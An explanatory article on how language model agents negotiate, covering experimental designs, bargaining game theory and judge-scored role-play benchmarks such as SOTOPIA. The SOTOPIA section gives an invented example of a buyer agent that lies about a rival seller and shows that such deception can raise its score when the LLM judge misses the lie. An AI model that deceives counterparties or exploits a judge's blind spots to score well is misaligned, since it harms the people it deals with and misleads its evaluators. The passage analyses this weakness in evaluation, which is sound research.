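# Strategic reasoning and goal pursuit by language model agents in negotiation and multi-party games

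## How language model agents bargain and what the basic terms mean

In a negotiation, parties exchange proposals and counter-proposals in search of an agreement that each prefers to having none. Computer scientists built negotiating programs long before the present generation of AI, but those programs mostly exchanged structured bids, made up of numbers and contract terms, without conversation. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can use ordinary sentences to ask questions, plead a tight budget, name a price or threaten to leave. People and firms have begun to let such models bargain for them.

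A language model agent is a language model with a goal, a memory of the exchange and the means to send messages or take actions over many turns. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and deals with a counterparty, which may be a human or a machine. Each side knows things the other does not, such as how much it could pay, how badly it needs a deal or which terms it cares about. Game theorists call these hidden facts a party's private type. An agent reasons strategically about a counterparty when it forms beliefs about the counterparty's private type (counterparty modelling) and chooses its messages and offers accordingly. The same description fits games with several players, where the hidden fact may be a secret role, but a bargain between two parties is the simplest case.

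### From prompt to outcome

Most experiments follow a similar pattern. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version, in which two agents negotiate over one item. Before the conversation begins, each agent receives a block of instructions called a system prompt. The prompt assigns the agent the role of buyer or seller, describes the item, and gives the formula that turns a price into a payoff. It also states the most the buyer may pay or the least the seller may accept, a number the other agent never sees.

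The seller posts a list price, the buyer responds, and the two alternate. On each turn the model writes its reasoning in a "Thought" that the other side cannot read, then issues up to three commands to the simulator. It can send a message, make a formal offer, accept or reject the standing offer, look up past market prices, or quit. The negotiation ends when one side accepts or quits, or after ten rounds. If there is no deal, both sides get zero.

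The prompt in this study also advises the model to open aggressively, make smaller concessions as the talks go on, and leave when leaving is the better option. A model's behavior in such an environment therefore reflects some coaching as well as what it would have done without the advice.

Keeping messages separate from offers matters because a scoring program cannot determine whether a seller who writes "these usually go for 900" is making an offer, dropping a hint or quoting the market. Bergemann and colleagues solve this by making only formal offers binding. Researchers who want more natural conversation have to identify the agreed terms another way. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between buyers and suppliers, the agents wrote free-form messages alongside their offers, and a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, extracted the final terms from the whole conversation.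 A numerical check rejected impossible values but would not catch a plausible misreading.

The pattern goes back at least to *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). Agents played landlord and tenant, each with a private table of payoffs, and wrote a private "mental note" before every public message. Two agents can both announce a deal while recording different terms in their notes, so the researchers counted a "hard" agreement only when the notes matched and both sides had used a fixed phrase. The design is still current, though the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date.

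An agent's private reasoning is sometimes hidden from the evaluator as well as from the other side. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) used a language model to grade sellers for honesty, and this judge saw the public messages and both sides' price limits but not the private reasoning.

### What "goal" means here

In these experiments, a goal is an objective assigned to the agent in its prompt. The prompt includes the instruction "maximise your payoff" and the payoff formula, so the researcher knows exactly what the agent should aim for and can score it.

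Habits from training can also conflict with what a model is assigned to do. Bergemann and colleagues attribute much of the poor bargaining in earlier studies to this conflict, because training rewards fluent and agreeable text, while a negotiator has to keep refusing for ten rounds. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of negotiation exercises adapted from business-school courses, found that a few models occasionally accepted deals worse than walking away. ERNIE-4.5 respected its walk-away value 95.0% of the time, while most of the 13 models did so at or close to 100% of the time. The researchers suggest a bias towards closing the deal, which is an interpretation, though a plausible one, since the prompt's instruction was against such deals.

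An agent may also fall short of its assignment because it does not use a skill it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the willingness to use a capability towards a given goal. The paper estimates what each model can do from small subtasks, then measures how much of that ability the model uses in the full task. Most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed. A weak bargaining result alone therefore does not show whether the model lacked the ability to do better or had it and did not use it.

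In this literature, "goal pursuit" means behaviour measured against an assigned payoff. Such behaviour doesn't settle whether a model has desires of its own, since a model without any could also show it.

### Reservation values, surplus and efficiency

A party's reservation value is the worst outcome it prefers to walking away. In a negotiation over price alone, it is a single figure, the reservation price. It depends on the party's best option without a deal, which negotiation teachers call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. According to the *reservation price* page of Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, the first step in finding it is to list the alternatives available if the talks fail.

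Suppose the owner of a bicycle will take no less than $200 and a buyer will pay no more than $300. These limits are their reservation values, and the range between them is the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. Any price inside it leaves both better off than no deal. A party's surplus is the difference between the price and its reservation value, so the two have $100 of surplus to divide. At a price of $230, the buyer gets $70, a surplus share of 70%, and the seller gets the other 30%. If the owner's minimum were $350, no price would suit both, and the right outcome would be no deal.

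Because of that last case, the deal rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in agreement, can be misleading. A high rate is good only when a zone exists. Bergemann and colleagues drew their price limits so that about 35% of the scenarios offered no gains from trade, and an agent that always makes a deal fails in all of those.

Once there is more than one issue on the table, the total itself can change. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. Many deals can pass this test, including very lopsided ones, so it does not pick a winner. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that does. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for what a deal gives the two parties and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for what each gets if talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible deal that maximises

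(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

with neither party below its fallback. The product looks arbitrary, but Nash derived it from conditions that are hard to object to one at a time. The outcome should be Pareto-efficient. It should treat the parties alike if their positions are interchangeable. Changing the units in which either party counts its payoff should not matter, and neither should striking out options that the parties would not have chosen anyway. Only the product rule meets all of these. It requires both parties' payoffs as inputs, however, so a researcher holding both tables can compute it and an agent holding one cannot. What agents should do when they see only their own side is a question for the theory of belief updating and equilibrium.

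Negotiation scholars distinguish creating value from claiming it. Zhu and colleagues measure the first by the "total pie", which is the sum of the two parties' surpluses, and the second by each party's share of that pie. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition between negotiation prompts in which prompts emphasising dominance helped agents claim value but had no significant effect on how much value the two sides created or whether they reached a deal.

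### A worked example

A buyer and a seller must settle a delivery date and a price. The buyer gets 60 points from fast delivery and 40 from a low price. The seller gets 70 points from a high price and 30 from slow delivery. Either can walk away with 40 points. They can also meet halfway on an issue, and each then gets half of its points for that issue.

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Joint surplus | Do both beat 40? |
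|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery, low price | 100 | 0 | 20 | No |
| Slow delivery, high price | 0 | 100 | 20 | No |
| Slow delivery, low price | 40 | 30 | −10 | No |
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| Fast delivery, high price | 60 | 70 | 50 | Yes |

Meeting halfway on both issues leaves each party 10 points above its walk-away value, but both do better if the buyer gives way on price and the seller gives way on delivery. The buyer then ends with 60 points and the seller with 70, and the joint surplus rises from 20 to 50. The halfway deal is therefore not Pareto-efficient. The trade is also the Nash solution, because the product of the two surpluses is 20 × 30 = 600, against 10 × 10 = 100 for the halfway deal, and no other combination of terms on the two issues gives a higher product.

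To claim value instead, the buyer could start from the trade and push the price a tenth of the way back down. The buyer would gain 4 points, ending with 64, and the seller would lose 7, ending with 63. The buyer would then have a larger share of a slightly smaller total.

The buyer's table shows that fast delivery matters more to it than price, but not what the seller would accept in return. If the seller's weights were reversed, with 70 points for slow delivery and 30 for a high price, the buyer's table would be exactly the same, yet a high price for fast delivery would give the seller only 30 points, less than it gets by leaving. If the buyer instead assumes that the seller's priorities match its own, 60 on delivery and 40 on price, every possible deal appears to add up to 100 points, and trading one issue against the other seems to gain nothing. Psychologists who study this error in people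 call it the fixed-pie assumption. To find the trade on purpose, the buyer has to learn that the seller cares more about price. It might ask, watch which issue the seller defends, or propose the package and see how the seller responds.

Differences in belief can create value just as differences in taste can. In one PieArena scenario, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm, and the profits depend on regulatory approval, which the inventor thinks is likely and the firm thinks is unlikely. A bonus paid only on approval is therefore worth a lot to the inventor, while the firm expects it to cost little, so both can prefer it to a bigger payment up front.

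The same deal can get very different efficiency scores depending on whether researchers subtract the walk-away values first. Zhu and colleagues divide the total pie by the largest pie available, which gives the halfway deal 20/50, or 40%. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) divides the sum of the parties' valuations by the best possible sum. Using the raw points in the table, that gives the same deal 100/130, or 77%.

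### Who sits on the other side

In self-play, a model negotiates against a separate copy of itself, and in cross-play, against different models. Self-play is convenient and can show whether a model reaches agreement and finds joint gains. It can't measure toughness when the pie is fixed, because the two copies' average share is half by construction. Davidson and colleagues point out that self-play can also mislead. A cooperative model may do well against a copy of itself but lose badly to a model that exploits cooperation, while a model that deadlocks with itself may beat weaker opponents. PieArena therefore uses self-play, which it calls mirror-play, to measure value creation, and cross-play to rank competitive strength.

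In work on training, "self-play" also means a procedure in which copies of a model play each other to generate new training data, as in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024).

Cross-play has its own weakness, since a good result may reflect a skilled agent or an accommodating opponent. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the opponent with a simulator. They set its hidden price limit, urgency and bargaining rule, and used a language model only to put its decisions into words. Every tested agent therefore faces the same counterparty, but the simulator behaves more regularly than a person or another model would.

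### Four abilities

The buyer in the worked example has several jobs to do, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

An agent that is buying something has to infer what the seller wants. To test this kind of inference, Davidson and colleagues asked each agent, before it made an offer, what the other side would accept. Zhang and colleagues collected agents' estimates of the other side's price limit, urgency and stance, and compared them with the true values.

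The agent then has to choose moves based on what it has inferred. A buyer that has worked out the seller's priorities but still proposes to meet halfway on everything gains nothing from knowing them. Agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) did something similar. Those given their partner's preferences modeled them accurately, and those that had to guess still beat chance, but the agents bargained more by anchoring (staying near the first figures mentioned) and making small adjustments than by searching for trades. Among the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but ranked ninth in the surplus it captured.

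An agent must also keep to its own limits. The buyer must refuse anything worth less than 40 points, however persuasive the seller is. The clearest test is a negotiation with no zone of possible agreement, where any deal breaks at least one side's limit. Bergemann and colleagues found that sellers running on o3 never broke their limit in such cases, while sellers running on GPT-4.1 did so 2.30% of the time. Bargaining skill doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to its limits. GLM-5.1 took the largest share of surplus per deal in TERMS-Bench, but it broke a hard rule in 1.33% of negotiations. These hard rules include the agent's own price limit.

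Finally, the agent has to hold a plan over many turns. A buyer that protects delivery in round two, then forgets why it mattered and concedes it in round six, loses the benefit of the trade. Holding a plan depends partly on the software around the model. Davidson and colleagues' agents could reread every public message but only their most recent private notes, so they could lose access to a plan they had written down early. Zhu and colleagues added two components to the model, one to track the other side's perspective and preferences and one to set goals and tactics for each round. On a job-offer exercise in self-play, these components raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 80.0% to 90.3% of the maximum joint value. GPT-5 scored 96.0% without them and 97.0% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

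## What game theory says about bargaining when goals are hidden

When one side doesn't know the other's payoffs, game theorists assign probabilities to their possible values. John Harsanyi introduced this model, called a Bayesian game, in the late 1960s.

Liang's lecture notes, *Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, give the standard definition of a game with private information. Each player has a private type and a set of possible actions. A prior gives the probability of every combination of types before anyone moves, and a payoff function determines each player's payoff from the types and actions. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every type a player might have. A seller needs only the action for its own type, but the buyer has to consider the seller's whole strategy because it doesn't know the seller's type.

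In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as it can on average, given the others' strategies. In symbols, player *i* with type θᵢ chooses the action *s*ᵢ that maximises

E[πᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ],

where πᵢ is the player's payoff and −*i* stands for everyone else. If the game has several turns, players also revise their beliefs after each move. Reasoning strategically then means updating beliefs about the other side's type from what it has done, predicting how each type would reply to each move available, and choosing the move with the best expected payoff.

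### A worked update

Suppose a seller is either eager and will take as little as 30, or firm and needs at least 60. The buyer considers the two equally likely. It values the good at 66, and its principal has authorised only two prices, 50 and 60. The buyer offers 50, and if the seller refuses, the buyer can make one last offer. A firm seller always refuses 50. An eager seller would profit at 50 but bluffs by refusing it 40% of the time.

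If the buyer could make only one offer, 50 would be better than 60. An eager seller would accept 50 because no better offer would follow, so the buyer's expected gain would be 0.5 × (66 − 50) = 8. Both types of seller would accept 60, which would give the buyer a certain gain of 6.

A refusal changes the odds. By Bayes' rule,

P(firm | refusal) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71.

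The chance that the seller is eager has dropped to about 0.29, so a last offer of 50 is now worth only about 4.6 to the buyer, while an offer of 60 is still worth 6. The buyer therefore offers 60, and an eager seller that bluffed gets that instead of 50. Bluffing can thus benefit the seller even when the buyer calculates correctly.

The result depends on the two authorised prices. If the buyer could make a final offer of 30, it would expect to gain about 10.3 even after the refusal (a 2/7 chance of gaining 36), and the eager seller, by bluffing, would have lost the 20 it could have made by accepting 50. The result also depends on whether the seller believes that the last offer is final.

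### "I think that you think"

The 40% bluffing rate in the example was an assumption. To see what rate a rational seller would choose, suppose that waiting for the second offer reduces the seller's gain by a tenth.

If eager sellers never bluffed, a refusal would prove that the seller was firm, and the buyer would raise its offer to 60. An eager seller that foresees this always refuses 50, because accepting brings a gain of only 20, while holding out for 60 brings 27 (30 less a tenth for waiting). A buyer that expects every seller to refuse learns nothing from a refusal and stays at 50. An eager seller that expects the buyer to stay at 50 accepts immediately, since it would lose 2 by waiting. Eager sellers then never bluff, which is the assumption the argument started from.

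Game theorists call a belief about the other side's type a first-order belief, a belief about the other side's beliefs a second-order belief, and so on. Reasoning at higher orders doesn't always help. If the buyer is naive and takes every refusal at face value, the seller that reasoned its way to accepting 50 loses 7 by doing so. A negotiator does best to reason one level deeper than its opponent, so it needs to estimate how deeply the opponent reasons.

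In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Here, that requires both sides to act with some randomness. Eager sellers bluff by refusing 60% of the time, so the chance that a refusing seller is eager is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. At that probability, offers of 50 and 60 are each worth 6 to the buyer. The buyer raises its offer after about 22% of refusals, which makes accepting and bluffing equally good for an eager seller. When eager sellers refused only 40% of the time, the buyer raised its offer after every refusal, so they could have gained by bluffing more often.

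*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys games in which an informed player moves and an uninformed player draws conclusions from the move. An equilibrium is separating if each type behaves differently, so that the buyer learns the type, and pooling if all types behave alike, so that the buyer learns nothing. The mixture above is partially revealing. Sobel also notes that Bayes' rule gives no answer after a move that no type was supposed to make, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Different assumptions about what the observer would then believe can support different equilibria, and many signalling games have a large number of them.

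### Why both sides shade their offers

Real price limits vary more finely than "eager" and "firm". *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a buyer and a seller who each submit one sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. Otherwise the seller keeps the good. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100.

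If both sides submitted their true limits, they would trade whenever the buyer's value was higher than the seller's cost. But because the price depends on what each side claims, a seller facing an honest buyer can gain by overstating its cost. If its cost is $40 and it asks $40, it sells 60% of the time at an average price of $55, for an expected gain of $9. If it asks $60, it sells only 40% of the time, but at an average price of $70, and its expected gain rises to $12. The buyer has a matching reason to bid below its true value.

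When both sides shade their offers, each has to allow for the other's shading. Liang finds the equilibrium by assuming that each party's offer rises linearly with its limit, then solving for two lines that are best responses to each other. With the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* expressed as fractions of $100, the seller asks ⅔*c* + ¼ and the buyer bids ⅔*v* + 1/12. A seller with a cost of $40 asks about $51.67 and a buyer with a value of $60 bids about $48.33, so they fail to trade even though a deal would have created $20 of surplus. The bid reaches the asking price only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least ¼, or $25.

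*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains that a party shades its price more when it is more likely to trade, because it then has more to gain from moving the price. A seller with no costs asks $25, while a seller with a cost of $75 asks exactly $75.

In this equilibrium, 9/32 of all possible pairs trade, with an average gain of ½, so the expected gain is 9/64. Under efficient trade, half of all pairs would trade with an average gain of ⅓, for an expected gain of 1/6. The bargainers therefore realise about 84% of the possible surplus, but only 9/16, or 56%, of the pairs that could gain from trade reach agreement. The missed deals are the ones with the smallest gains, so a researcher who counts deals would rate the same play much lower than one who adds up surplus.

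These straight-line strategies are only one equilibrium of the game. In *Case 1* of Liang's notes, both sides name the same fixed price if they can trade at it without a loss, and otherwise decline to trade. With a price of $50, this convention realises 75% of the possible surplus. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes uncountably many more equilibria, some of which produce no gains at all. For instance, a buyer that always bids $0 and a seller that always asks $100 are in equilibrium because neither can profit by changing alone. Human subjects in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* nonetheless captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as the straight-line equilibrium predicts. To predict play between two agents, a theorist would first have to know which equilibrium, if any, they both expect.

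### When rational bargainers fail to trade

It is natural to ask whether better rules could recover the missing 16%. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rules can recover all of it. Their theorem has these conditions:

- One seller and one buyer may exchange a single indivisible object for money, and both are risk-neutral.
- Each knows its own valuation but not the other's. The valuations are independent, each can fall anywhere in some interval with positive probability density, and the two intervals overlap.
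- Participation is voluntary, so each party, knowing its own valuation, must expect at least no loss.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no equilibrium of any bargaining procedure leads to trade exactly when the buyer's valuation is higher than the seller's.

The revelation principle allows one proof to cover "any procedure", including haggling of any length in any language. Suppose that some procedure had an efficient equilibrium. A mediator could ask each side in confidence for its limit and then play that side's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. Neither side would gain by lying, because the mediator would then play its strategy using the wrong limit. So it is enough to prove that no scheme built on honest reports can be efficient.

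Ausubel and colleagues give a version of the proof that shows where the shortfall comes from. A mediator can make honest reporting each side's best choice by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Each side then receives the whole gain from trade and has no reason to misreport. But the trade creates that gain only once, so someone else must fund the second share. The mediator could try to collect the money through entry fees, but a fee must not drive away the buyer or seller who expects to gain least, and in the uniform example a seller with a cost of $100 expects to gain nothing. The subsidy needed there is about $16.67, as large as the entire expected gain from trade. Every other efficient scheme with honest reporting gives the parties the same expected payoffs, apart from fixed sums, so changing the payment rule doesn't reduce the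 subsidy needed.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also show that, in the uniform example, the straight-line equilibrium's 84% is the largest share of the possible expected surplus that any voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can achieve in equilibrium.

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies only under certain conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. The rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" is fully efficient there because no valuations lie between those values. An experiment that draws price limits from a short list can fall outside the theorem for the same reason. Full efficiency is also easy to achieve when both sides know that a mutually beneficial deal exists, since any fixed price between the seller's range of costs and the buyer's range of values will work. Competition can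 also reduce the efficiency loss. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies the same motive to misrepresent valuations in larger markets, where, according to Ausubel and colleagues, the loss can shrink with the square of the number of traders on each side.

Matters get worse if the seller knows something about the good that affects its value to the buyer. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10,000 to its owner, and is worth 50% more to the buyer, who can't judge its condition. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars below $6,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $3,000 to their owners and $4,500 to the buyer, who would lose $1,500 on average. The buyer would expect a loss at any other price too, so no cars are sold, even though every sale could have benefited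 both sides.

When information is hidden, even sensible bargainers miss some deals that would benefit both sides, so a researcher who knows both parties' limits can see every missed deal but can't count each one as a mistake. Some still are. In the uniform example, two bargainers who walk away from a $60 surplus have departed from the best equilibrium.

That equilibrium also faces a practical objection. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that with probability 7/32 the sealed offers reveal a small gain from trade that the rules then forbid the parties to take. Two people, or two chatbots, would probably start talking again. If they can, each will anticipate this in the opening offer, and the equilibrium no longer holds. The theorem still applies when further rounds are allowed. Some deals that would have failed are instead made late, and the delay also loses some of the gain from trade.

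### What patience is worth

Even when nothing is hidden, each side has bargaining power because waiting makes a deal worth less. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) considered two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Each round of waiting multiplies the first player's payoff by *d*₁ and the second's by *d*₂. Both numbers are below 1, and a higher number means a more patient player.

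A proposer need only offer the other side as much as it could get by refusing and making its own proposal a round later. Let *x* be the first player's share when it proposes and *y* the second player's share when *it* proposes. Then *x* = 1 − *d*₂*y* and *y* = 1 − *d*₁*x*, which together give

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If both players have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%. If the second player's factor falls to 0.8, the first proposer gets 71%. As both become very patient, the split approaches half each. The players agree in the first round because both can work out where the talks would lead. If each round instead costs each player a fixed sum, the first proposer takes the whole pie when their cost is lower than the other player's, and gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost when theirs is higher.

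When limits are hidden, waiting also conveys information. An eager seller has more surplus to lose by holding out than a firm one, so willingness to wait is some evidence of firmness. Cramton (1984), in an earlier paper also titled *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, constructed an equilibrium in which bargainers who expect large gains settle early and those who expect small gains settle late. On this account, a strike or a long silence can be rational, because accepting the losses from delay can convince the other side of something it would not take on trust.

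Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, compared Rubinstein's formula with bargaining between two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model long since superseded. When the agents knew each other's price limits, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant as its cost varied, and the seller gained from making the first offer, both as the theory predicts. Telling an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly also shifted the price in the predicted direction. However, the researchers gave the agents no numerical discount factors and inferred them afterwards from the prices. An agent that habitually splits every surplus in the same proportion would also produce a constant share.

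### When words carry information

So far the parties have only made or refused offers, and both actions have consequences. Language model agents also send messages, which economists call cheap talk if sending them does not directly affect anyone's payoff and they bind nobody.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender who talks to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, when their interests partly diverge, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their preferences, the more informative the talk can be.

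Suppose a contractor knows how many days a job will take, anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. The client wants to schedule exactly that number, while the contractor would like 10 days more. If the client believed precise figures, the contractor would pad them. But the contractor can credibly say "under 30" or "over 30", and the client responds by scheduling 15 or 65 days. This works because a contractor with a 30-day job would like 40 days, which is midway between 15 and 65, so a contractor with a shorter or longer job prefers to tell the truth. If the contractor wanted only 2 extra days, they could credibly distinguish five ranges. If they wanted 25 or more, the client could learn nothing from what they said.

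Haggling over a single price is close to that last case. Both eager and firm sellers want the buyer to believe "I can't go below 60". If the buyer would believe it, both types would say it, so hearing it would leave the buyer at even odds. Sobel calls an outcome a babbling equilibrium when messages don't depend on the sender's type and the receiver ignores them. The refusal in the worked example was more informative than this claim would be, because an eager seller risked something by refusing.

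Agents that would never honestly exchange their price limits may still honestly exchange their priorities. A seller that cares much more about price than delivery gains when the buyer knows this, because a misinformed buyer would concede on the wrong issue. But the seller may exaggerate how much delivery matters to get more in return for conceding on it, so an honest exchange is not guaranteed.

The theory gives negotiators a reason to make false statements, but these deceive only if someone believes them. Experiments are needed to measure how often models lie and whether the lies work.

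### What the theory assumes about the players

These results assume that the odds are common knowledge, meaning that all players know them, know that the others know them, and so on. Experiments with language models often omit this condition. In another part of their study, Deng and colleagues told each agent nothing about the other's limit, and they note that without a prior this isn't a well-defined game. Their agents traded in about 92% of cases, above the ceilings they cite from related theoretical models. Those models concern rational players with shared odds, so the result doesn't refute them. Agents can complete more deals by shading their offers less than a best response would, but they risk losing out to a tougher opponent. Bergemann and colleagues show both sides the same historical prices, which gives them a common basis for guessing but not a stated prior.

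The theory also takes each player's preferences as fixed. In early trials, Deng and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated their minimum acceptable price as a target, and removing nearly all of this behaviour took repeated instructions in the prompt. If an agent isn't acting on its assigned payoff, an equilibrium computed from that payoff is for a different game from the one being played. With three or more players, even correct equilibrium play may not protect an agent, because the others can combine against it.

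A good offer also doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. A model might have worked through the other side's possible types, recalled a formula from a textbook, or followed the haggling habit of meeting near the middle. One way to tell these apart is to change the odds and see whether the offers change. In the worked example, a buyer who learns that eager sellers refuse 80% of the time should stop raising its offer after a refusal, because an offer of 50 is then worth about 7.1 to the buyer, while an offer of 60 is still worth 6.

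## Role-played conversations scored by a judge

Game theory needs a payoff for every outcome, but much everyday bargaining has no set payoffs. Someone may want a friend to share the driving on a long trip, and the friend may have a private reason to refuse, but neither could say how many points each outcome is worth. To test language model agents in situations like this, researchers have them role-play the conversation and ask another language model, the LLM judge, to grade it.

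*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the environment that most later work of this kind uses. It has 40 characters and 90 scenes, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers checked by hand. Each character has a profile with an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Both agents read the same description of the scene, and each receives a private goal. Agents playing friends, relatives or romantic partners see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing.

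The agents then take turns to speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The conversation ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. Five pairs of characters play each scene, which makes 450 tasks. Afterwards the judge, originally GPT-4, scores each agent on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
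| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship, or the agent's reputation, got better or worse |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost, now and later |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide |
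| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke a norm or a law |

An agent can't earn points for keeping secrets or following social rules, because the researchers treat both as the baseline. The overall score is the unweighted average of all seven scores.

### One scene, several scores

In one scene, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so at most one of them can fully succeed. These figures are targets, which are looser than reservation values. The buyer's goal doesn't imply that it should refuse to pay $85, and no formula gives the value of that price, so the judge has to decide it.

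Suppose the two settle at $85 after a pleasant chat, and the judge gives the buyer 5 for goal completion and 1 for relationship. If the buyer instead invents a rival seller with an identical chair for $70, calls the owner greedy, and gets the chair for $80, its goal score rises to 10 and its financial score rises by a point. If the judge spots the lie, takes 3 points off for social rules, and lowers the relationship score from 1 to −2, the overall score doesn't change. The dishonest buyer scores higher if the judge misses the lie, and also in any study that reports only goal completion. The scores in this example are invented, but they are combined the way SOTOPIA combines them.

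The same pattern appears weakly in real scores. On a set of difficult tasks, people who played against GPT-4 averaged 5.95 for goal completion, while GPT-4 averaged 4.85 against people. The people also averaged −0.60 on social rules, where GPT-4 lost no points. Only the difference in goal completion was statistically significant.

### Scores then and now

The original ranking of models is now out of date. GPT-4 judged the conversations, and each model's scores were averaged over different partners. GPT-4 scored 7.62 for goal completion, GPT-3.5 6.45, Llama-2-70b-chat 5.38 and MPT-30b-chat 4.10. Zhou and colleagues picked the 20 tasks that looked hardest for GPT-4, called SOTOPIA-hard, to compare models with people. People who played these tasks with each other averaged 6.15.

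The transcripts are more instructive than the gap in average scores, because the researchers had chosen tasks that gave GPT-4 trouble, and people might have had a much smaller lead on the other 430. A GPT-4 buyer with a target of $454 sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so any further haggling pushed the price above its target. People in the same position shaded their offers, as buyers should under the theory, opening at $400 and often settling below $454. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest a compromise, while people held out for their own choice. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people.

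Later papers use the name SOTOPIA-hard for 70 tasks drawn from only 14 scenes, each with five pairs of characters, so the tasks amount to far fewer than 70 independent tests. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole scenes when it estimates uncertainty. Even on all 450 tasks, the 95% interval for one improvement of 1.1 points ran from about 0.4 to 1.9.

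Gaps between leading models are usually smaller than that. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as both the partner and the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.42 for goal completion on the full set and 6.64 on the hard tasks. GPT-4o scored 8.19 and 6.97, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.09 and 6.65, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.92 and 6.20. Models built for step-by-step reasoning had no visible advantage, but all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-4o had the best hard-task score of any model without extra training, though some of that lead may come from the judge favoring its own style.

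*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a newer model, scored from 6.95 to 8.77 on hard tasks, depending on which of four models played its partner. That range is wider than the spread among the off-the-shelf models in the GPT-4o comparison.

Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. Wang, Chong and colleagues tested Sotopia-RL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train agents on these tasks, and reported scores of 8.31 on the full set and 7.17 on the hard tasks. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* reported 4.79 and 3.00 for the same method.

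### Forty conversations with the same person

In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) put each pair of characters through 40 episodes in a row, giving each character a new goal every time. In one version, each agent's prompt included the full record of every earlier episode. In another, it included a 200- to 300-word summary of each earlier episode, covering what had happened, which negotiating techniques either side had used, and what the agent had learned about the other character.

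With the full records, goal scores fell as the episodes went on for all three models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's fell the most. The agents confused their current goals with old ones and sometimes confused themselves with the other character. With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed near the top of the scale throughout, and Llama 3.1's scores fell much less. The decline with full records therefore reflects how these models coped with very long prompts more than how well they negotiated.

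The near-perfect scores also had a simple explanation, since an agent could do well in most of the scenes without remembering anything. So Goel and Zhu wrote five scenes that depend on earlier ones. In one, a character needs the answer to a trivia question from a friend on the opposing team, who once asked for the same favour in the same position. Goal scores dropped sharply in these scenes. Four models with summaries averaged between 6.6 and 6.9, while GPT-4o with no memory averaged 5.9, so the summaries helped by only about a point.

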